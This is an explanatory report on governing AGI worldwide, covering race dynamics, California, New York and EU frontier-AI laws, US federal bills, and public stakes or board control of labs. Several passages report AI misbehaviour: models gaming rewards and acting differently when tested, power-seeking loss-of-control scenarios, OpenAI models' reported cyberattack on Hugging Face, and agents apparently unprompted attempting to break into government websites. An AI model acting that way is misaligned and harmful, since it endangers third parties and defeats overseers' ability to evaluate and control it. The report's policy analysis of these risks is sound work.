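# Strategies for governing AGI worldwide: regulating and owning labs, a joint public project, shared access, and an enforcement body

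## What problem do the four strategies address?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can. A few private companies, most of them American, are trying to build it. Researchers, officials and many of the companies' own employees worry about the outcome, and they have proposed four kinds of strategy for governing AGI worldwide: change how the companies behave, through rules, shares or board seats; build AGI in a joint international project; spread access and profits widely; or give some body the power to stop dangerous projects.

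### Terms

Researchers have not agreed on where AGI begins. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require a system at least as good as the most competent people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms in its charter, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this definition leaves open which tasks count. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that even humans have general intelligence and call the concept of AGI flawed. A few researchers think AGI is already here. The disagreement matters because a treaty that takes effect "when AGI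 arrives" is of little use if its parties cannot agree whether it has arrived.

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at all intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues picture a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research could help build its successors, though how quickly is in dispute.

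Frontier labs are the companies building the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and those systems are called frontier models. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab runs. A lab can use compute to serve customers, make models more capable or make them safer. All three uses draw on the same chips, so safety work leaves less compute for the other two, even at a lab with no rivals.

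Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding behaviour they like, and Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. A capable system may find an unintended route to the reward. It may also behave well in training but act differently in use, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour and nobody can see which of them is behind it. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, so passing a test is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems.

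### Three dangers

Loss of control is the danger that an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it and that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being shut down, so a system with the wrong goal could harm people as a by-product, even if it isn't hostile. Rendall and colleagues do not treat this as certain. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, and a review from the same year whose author found it hard to be very confident either way. Opinion surveys are weak evidence for such a large claim. More concrete evidence is that current systems already sometimes knowingly break rules to get reward.

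Misuse does not require a failure of alignment, because a capable system can obey a person who directs it to do something harmful. In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) described AI that could reinvent dangerous chemicals and help write malware. It argues for international action because a country can regulate its own labs perfectly and still suffer an attack prepared with a model from another country. It also estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years, so many more people will soon be able to do what only a frontier lab can do today.

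Concentration of power is the danger that no one else will be able to check whoever controls the strongest AI. Good alignment does not protect against this and may make it worse, because an obedient system serves whoever gives the orders. Most discussion concerns a state that gains a decisive lead over its rivals. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence, which some in Washington see as the defence against foreign tyranny, could just as well empower a dictator at home.

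Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Keeping the weights of the strongest models in one well-guarded building makes misuse harder but greatly increases the risk of concentrated power. Publishing the weights reduces that risk but makes misuse easier. Supporters of the four strategies disagree in large part because they fear different dangers most.

### The logic of a race

In a race, developers or states cut safety work because they fear a rival will build AGI first. Suppose one of three labs considers spending an extra month on safety. Waiting would make catastrophe a little less likely for everybody, including its competitors, but only that lab would lose customers and its lead.

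Gan turns this into a model. Three labs approach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the stakes of all, and the lab that arrives early has better odds of a commercial prize. How much must one more month of delay cut the total hazard before a lab will accept it? If a single rule slowed all the labs together, nobody would lose ground, and the answer would simply be the monthly discount rate $r$, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. A lab deciding alone has a higher hurdle:

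$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs, $\kappa$ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by $N$ because each lab counts only its own $1/N$ of the hazard. The other term is the value of taking the prize from rivals. With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times as high as under the common rule.

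In the model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while labs under a common rule take 69 months with a 6 percent chance. If just one lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57 percent. One lab slowing down by itself therefore achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

The levels deserve little trust because they depend on assumed inputs. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research, which means the model is not evidence that real labs race this hard. The ordering holds when the inputs change, and with a starting risk of 25 percent, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4 percent.

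There is less evidence about behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who lagged chose the unsafe option more often. Players in a stylised game may not behave like the board of a frontier lab, but people inside the labs describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes both companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a common pace.

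Competition does not always work against safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. For example, an airline loses passengers if its planes crash. But this commercial pressure works best when the harm falls on paying customers, and most victims of the three dangers would have no connection to the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also observes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

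A race makes each danger worse in a somewhat different way. It raises the risk of losing control of AI by taking time and money from alignment research and, Rendall and colleagues argue, by making the United States and China less able to cooperate on safety. It raises the risk of misuse by weakening safety testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company trims its safety tests to ship sooner and the others match it, until all are less safe and none has gained an advantage. Governments face a similar choice, and Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness in 2023. A race also worsens the danger of concentrated power, because those who believe the winner takes everything have a reason to work in secret, which keeps the public from objecting. The same belief gives a state that is falling behind a motive to attack before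 it is too late, so Rendall and colleagues count war among the risks of racing.

In Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. One way to make a race safer is therefore to have fewer labs, but that concentrates power. Another is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately, so that none can get ahead. In the model, this slows labs as much as a common rule does, but the model leaves out foreign rivals and misuse.

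### Who should decide how to build and use AGI?

One strategy leaves AGI to private labs, on terms that outsiders help to set. Legislatures can require licences, tests and audits, and public bodies or shareholders can try to steer a lab from within. The mildest form is a voluntary promise, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It commits each company to internal safety controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the accord to leave the race unchanged, because each lab still gains just as much by going faster.

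A joint project would move the decision to governments. Several states would own an organisation that develops advanced AI with its own researchers and compute. The idea comes from the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, which proposed an international monopoly on dangerous atomic work but were never carried out. If a joint project had no competitors, there would be no race, but the outcome would then depend almost entirely on who controlled the project.

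Advocates of sharing would rather have no central decision-maker. They want many countries, firms and people to be able to use strong AI, through cheap access or open weights, or at least to receive part of the windfall, meaning profits large enough to be a noticeable share of world output. Receiving money is different from having access, because a government that gets a yearly payment from an AI company gains no say over its models.

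The remaining strategy, an enforcement body, would leave development to others and only inspect their projects and have forbidden ones stopped. This depends entirely on verification, the methods by which parties check that others keep an agreement. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a ban could last forever, since better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually. In the most drastic proposals, a single actor would have the authority to stop every other AGI project.

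### An early map

Ho and colleagues drew up one of the first systematic lists of what international institutions might do about AI. The group of eleven, several of them at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, identified eight functions and sorted them into four model institutions. Four of the functions concern research and the spread of technology, and the other four concern rulemaking and enforcement.

| Institution | Functions | Precedents | Main difficulties | Nearest strategy |
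|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Politicisation; too little science to summarise | None; it could inform all four |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards; support their implementation; monitor compliance; control inputs such as chips | International Civil Aviation Organization; International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Getting states to join; keeping up with the technology | Rules for labs, shading into an enforcement body |
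| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop frontier AI; distribute it and enable access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous technology along with the useful kind | Shared access, with something of a joint project |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct or support safety research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing safety researchers away from the labs | A joint project that does not build AGI |

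The paper's institutions match the four strategies only loosely. The Governance Organization's role ranges from self-reporting by states to inspections for large data centres, but Ho and colleagues give it no power to shut a project down. The Safety Project resembles a joint laboratory but would leave companies to build AGI. The paper does not discuss shares in labs or seats on their boards, and it treats concentration of power mainly as an issue between states, hardly ever as one between a lab or a government and its own public. It does not claim that its grouping is the best one, but its table is useful for showing that a single institution can serve several strategies.

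### Five tests

Five questions help in comparing proposals this different. One is whether a proposal reduces all three dangers or reduces one while increasing another. A measure can also sound strict but achieve little, as the lone lab in Gan's model shows.

Whom does it empower? Every remedy hands some decision to somebody, and it is only as good as that somebody in a bad year.

What does it cost? Money is part of the answer, but so are medicines that arrive later and the surveillance that serious inspection requires.

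Whether a strategy can start in time depends on how soon AGI or superintelligence will exist. Estimates of this are called timelines. Researchers in the 2023 survey estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, so an agreement that takes fifteen years to negotiate may come too late.

An agreement also needs the consent of states, which hesitate to sign when they suspect that others will cheat secretly or that inspectors will steal confidential information. Ho and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention never got a verification regime, even though hardly anyone defends the weapons it bans.

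## What can rules imposed on AI labs achieve?

The main economic argument for regulating AI labs, instead of relying on their promises, is that each lab loses much less by slowing down under a common rule than by slowing down alone. But few of the rules in force slow labs down. Most require labs to publish safety plans and report serious accidents, and American lawmakers are still arguing about who should be able to stop a dangerous model.

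### How each instrument works

A safety framework is a document in which a lab explains which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Labs began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Once the law requires one, a lab can't quietly drop it when a competitor gets ahead, and the state can sue a lab that violates its own framework. But the lab still writes the framework, so it can make its commitments vague enough that they are hard to break.

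Incident reports let regulators learn from failures. In aviation, pilots report near misses as well as crashes, so manufacturers can often fix a fault before it kills anyone. AI incident reports could include near misses too, but current laws mostly require reports of actual harm.

Testing by outsiders before release gives people with no stake in the launch a chance to find problems. It also stops labs from cutting back their tests to keep up with a rival's schedule. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make such testing compulsory. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Whoever runs the test, a pass is less reassuring when the model recognises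 that it is being tested.

Licensing requires a lab to show that its model is safe enough, as a drug company does before selling a new medicine, instead of requiring a regulator to show that the model is dangerous. This is a much stronger control, but it is slow and favours large companies that can afford the process. Neither the American states nor the European Union (EU) requires frontier labs to hold a licence.

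Liability makes a lab pay for harm it has caused, which gives the lab a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This incentive is weaker for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the lab's expected payment is at most $5 billion, so it has a financial reason to spend only up to $5 billion on eliminating a risk that would justify spending up to $100 billion.

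Courts are just starting to deal with such cases. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face. A class action followed. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence.

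The power to block a model is the most direct tool. It works partly as a threat, since a lab has less reason to train a model it may not be able to sell. The strength of the threat depends on who decides whether to block a model and how much they must prove first.

### The laws in force in December 2026

SB 1047, California's first attempt, was far stricter than its current law. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* also lists requirements for extensive testing before and after launch and for reporting incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Critics had warned that it would make California less competitive, and Newsom objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and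 ignored how risky their uses were.

A year later he signed SB 53, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. It took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send California summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require outside testing or an off switch.

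The practical effect of the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* depends on the statute's definitions. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model contributes to it in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A reportable "critical safety incident" generally requires that someone has already been killed or injured, or that a catastrophe has happened. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

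The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, forbade developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she had already agreed with the legislature to rewrite much of it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes. The final version, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, omits the ban. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

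New York's final RAISE Act will require the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The two laws differ in enforcement. New York will give labs 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, so New York could tighten some requirements without passing another law.

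The EU's AI Act goes further than either state. It sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this category. Developers of these models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. An official code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the law.

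| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU), systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to apply | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026; models already on the market by August 2, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
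| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside testing before release | No, but labs must disclose any they use | No, but labs must disclose any they use | The code generally expects it, with exceptions |
| Power to stop a model | No | No | The European Commission can restrict or recall it |

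Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* is the source for the New York penalties, and it notes that only the attorney general can sue, not the people harmed. For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, while California's $1 million would be 0.005 percent of revenue. A fine that small can embarrass a frontier lab but is unlikely to delay a model's release.

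### Federal policy in the United States

President Donald Trump has resisted binding AI rules from Congress and tried to remove those made by states. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from those states. But an executive order cannot overturn a state law without Congress or a court, and New York went ahead with RAISE.

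Trump signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026, and called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he suggested about ten people would watch over the effort and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law "over time". The companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse.

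Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, had told the Senate in a coalition letter that this kind of commitment was not enough. They asked for government safety standards and compulsory independent audits, and wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could build on. They argued that voluntary openness goes only as far as the companies allow. Labs do sometimes stop voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting. But outsiders cannot count on labs to do this, or check the cases in which a lab decided to go ahead.

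The main safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Labs would have to disclose their safety practices and submit to audits by licensed independent verifiers. Most importantly, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit a model in an emergency, which PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* describes as an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI has endorsed the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

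Anthropic had been circulating a weaker draft of its own, which Politico published on October 16. Both texts use the same casualty and dollar figures, and they differ mainly in who must convince whom. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before a model could be suspended. The department would have to show that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and that it came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

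*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would also have to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a ban would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not banning the model.

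Imminence is a poor test for rare disasters. Suppose evaluators think that a model has a 2 percent chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths, which would justify a considerable delay, but a judge could reasonably find that such an unlikely attack is not imminent. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, because its emergency power also depends on imminent risk. But the Secretary can act faster under the Act, without first preparing a court case.

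A good argument for Anthropic's position is that a government that can suspend any model can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim, who harshly criticizes the draft, thinks it came from a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Judicial review is a sensible protection, but it doesn't have to come before the suspension. A law could let the department suspend a model for a few weeks and require a judge to confirm or lift the order, weighing the harm on both sides.

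Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the company's ideas about pacing AI development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and objects that a company's opening proposal anchors everyone else's. Cimino admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

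Both bills would replace the states' frontier AI laws, including SB 53 and RAISE, but leave child-safety laws alone. That could be a good trade if the federal law is stronger. Anthropic's draft does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could tighten it, and Congress has been slow to act. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).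 The FRONTIER Act was still in committee that September.

### A test case: OpenAI's agents on government websites

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had used US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had collected public information from the Census Bureau and from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials and no access to private data. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation.

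The research lab Transluce was also looking. It had found traces of agents on the open web and took some of what it learned to OpenAI. Its report with collaborators, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes two crude, failed hacking attempts, one against a civil rights database of the US Department of Education and one against Canada's national archives. Other agents had probed websites of the White House, several federal departments and five states, sometimes in violation of the sites' rules. Transluce could not clearly trace all of this to OpenAI, and it found no case in which an agent obtained non-public information.

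Nobody was hurt, and most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was routine research. But a model trying to break into a government database, apparently without being asked, is the kind of early warning regulators would want to hear about. Which of the rules would have ensured that they heard about it?

| Rule | Would it require the lab to detect this? | Would it require a report to government? | Would it require a halt? |
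|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Partly: the lab must manage catastrophic risks from internal use, by methods it chooses | Probably not, as nobody was hurt | No |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Much as in California | Probably not, though the deadline would be shorter | No |
| EU AI Act | Partly: the lab must look for and reduce systemic risks | Probably not, as failed attempts did no serious harm | Not automatically; the Commission could demand changes |
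| White House accord | Yes, but without penalties | No, only to a committee of the lab's own board | No |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Perhaps, through audits | Uncertain for an attempt that did no harm | Almost certainly not: no imminent catastrophe |
| Anthropic's draft, if passed | Perhaps, through evaluators and its rules on escaped models | Evaluators would report only an imminent risk, within 72 hours | Almost certainly not: a court would need proof of imminent catastrophe |

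The accord comes closest to addressing the problem explicitly, because it commits companies to controls that stop models from hacking other systems. But it came four days after OpenAI's disclosure and carries no penalties. The binding laws have penalties but define incidents so narrowly that a failed break-in probably does not count. Even the Hugging Face attack, which Altman called the most severe event OpenAI had seen, was far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

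A better reporting rule would cover any attempt by a model to get into a computer system without permission, but not routine browsing. It would apply even if the attempt failed or the lab had not released the model. It would also need independent monitoring, because a lab cannot report what it has not noticed. RAISE will let members of the public report critical safety incidents, as California's law already does, which gives a group like Transluce an official channel for its findings. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

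Stopping a model over two clumsy failures would be excessive, and a regulator with that power would probably cause many needless delays. It would make more sense to require the lab to cut the agents' internet access until it could explain what happened. None of these rules clearly allows such a limited response, except perhaps the Commission's power to ask for specific safety measures.

### What speaks for regulation

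Regulation can start with existing institutions. California enforces SB 53 through its attorney general, and New York put its new office inside a department that has supervised banks and insurers for years. Nobody has to negotiate a treaty or build a laboratory first, which is a major advantage over a joint project for anyone who expects AGI within a few years.

Regulating labs also keeps several of them in business. Customers can leave a lab that behaves badly, employees can move to a competitor, and no single organisation controls all of the strongest AI. For people who most fear concentration of power, rules on labs are therefore less risky than a monopoly. Rules do much less to limit a race between labs, unless they slow every lab or stop labs from cutting tests.

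Supporters of starting small argue that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to begin with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. New York's shorter deadline shows that a second law can improve on the first. But laws get weaker as they pass through a legislature. California gave up SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and New York its ban on dangerous releases. Starting small is a good plan only if something later forces the next step, and Congress still could not agree on one after the incidents of summer 2026.

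The direct costs look modest for the companies these laws cover. If a lab hired ten people at $400,000 each to write frameworks and reports, it would spend $4 million a year, or 0.8 percent of revenue at California's $500 million threshold and much less at a frontier lab. Delay is more expensive, because if a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, a month of compulsory testing could cost its developer up to that much, and users would get the model's benefits a month later. These figures are only illustrations, but the gap between them helps explain why labs may readily support transparency rules and object to a power to block releases.

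### Objections and replies

A California or US federal law cannot slow down a lab in Beijing. If rules bind only some competitors, the others may take the lead, and the safety gain shrinks, much as it does when a single lab slows down in Gan's model. Trump made a version of this argument on the day of the accord, when he said the race with China would have no second place.

National laws can reach many labs, including foreign ones. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, and few labs want to give up that many customers. Most frontier labs are in the United States, so American rules would cover much of the frontier for now. But a government can't use market access to influence a lab that doesn't need its market. And because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, national rules can delay the spread of dangerous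 abilities but probably can't prevent it. Closing these gaps would require international rules.

**Regulators know less than the labs.** The people who built a frontier model understand it best, and labs pay them far more than a government agency would. Evaluators also face a problem that money alone cannot fix. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for federal rules, objects that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. If a law requires audits before anyone knows how to do them, labs may get certificates without their models becoming much safer.

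This is a strong argument against treating audits as proof of safety, but a weaker one against regulation. Outsiders with public data and no legal powers found things about OpenAI's agents that the company had not. Regulators can also learn from the labs' own staff. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company ignored them. Regulators can protect such employees with few resources and without a mature science of evaluation.

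Regulatory capture means that an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. AI labs have money and expertise that lawmakers need, and Anthropic has already drafted a bill that lawmakers could use. A careful lab may want its rivals to follow the same rules, so OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act's audits does not mean they are weak. The market for evaluators is a clearer danger. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take fees from the labs they examine, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expects them to compete by offering the easiest audits at the lowest price.

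Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate securities and could shop around for a generous rating. Banning fees that depend on the result does not solve this, because a lab can still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Licensing evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, would help. It would help more if the regulator assigned an evaluator to each lab and paid it from a levy on all labs, although the regulator would still need protection from lobbying.

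**Models used only inside the lab.** A rule that applies at release doesn't cover a model that is never released. It may even give a lab a reason to delay the release and use the model for its own research, where it could speed up the development of the next generation of AI. Models can pose risks before release. OpenAI's review of its agents, for example, concerned training and evaluation, before any customer was involved.

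Lawmakers have partly recognized this. SB 53 requires the summaries on internal use, RAISE will require labs to report whether an incident involved internal use, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer includes companies that have only begun to train a model. But these provisions depend largely on what a lab chooses to look for and write down. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but neither SB 53 nor RAISE gives a state inspector a routine right to examine an unreleased one.

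## What would public shares or board seats in the labs change?

A director can ask what a lab's unreleased models are doing, and a majority of directors can dismiss an executive who won't answer. Board seats therefore appeal to people who worry that rules on releasing models apply too late. In 2026, Sam Altman, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump all talked about giving the American public part of the labs. They had very different stakes in mind, and the effect of a stake depends mostly on the rights that come with it.

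### What each kind of right can stop

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on profit and a vote. The claim on profit doesn't let the owner stop a lab from doing anything. If a public fund owned half of OpenAI in non-voting shares, it would get half of any dividend but have no say over any model.

The US government's stake in the chip maker Intel is a close precedent for public shares in a lab. In August 2025, the government turned $8.9 billion of grants and other promised money into 9.9 percent of the company. Intel announced that the government would get no board seat or right to information, and would vote with the board on nearly everything. By July 2026, the shares had risen almost 400 percent during a general rally in chip stocks, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. A government can help a company even as a passive owner. Patterson and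 Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had urged other technology executives, including Apple's Tim Cook, to consider Intel when they needed chips.

Votes give more power, but indirectly. Shareholders elect directors and decide on mergers and changes to the company's charter. Managers, not shareholders, decide whether to train or release a model, and the board can overrule them. A shareholder who wants to stop a release therefore needs a majority of the board or a chief executive who fears losing the job.

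A golden share is a single share with special rights, usually a veto over certain decisions. Trump obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy it. The share doesn't entitle the government to any profits, but Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel’s Proposed Acquisition* (2025) reports that the company needs the consent of the President or his designee to move its headquarters, send production abroad or close plants early. The share also comes with a board seat, which Trump (2025) gave to a Commerce Department lawyer in a letter to the company. In the same letter, he gave the vetoes to an under secretary.

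A golden share in a lab could cover other decisions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model or copying its weights to a foreign data centre. It would work faster than a lawsuit or a shareholder vote, and the government would not need to take any share of the profits. The danger is that it would give very few people the power to decide, and in U.S. Steel's case the President holds that power.

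### How control from inside has worked

OpenAI's early board had about as much formal power as a board can have. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

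A law firm hired by the new board concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety. So the episode didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous model, but it did show that directors can lose to employees who can take their skills elsewhere. Public directors would have the same problem unless the government could also restrain the lab that hired those employees next.

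In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Its chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit still controlled the company and held equity worth about $130 billion. This stake was roughly 26 percent of the company, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the directors and can remove them.

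The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the restructuring. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, one condition was a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation requiring directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. In a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the Foundation oversees these decisions through a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand that the company reduce a risk and can halt a release.

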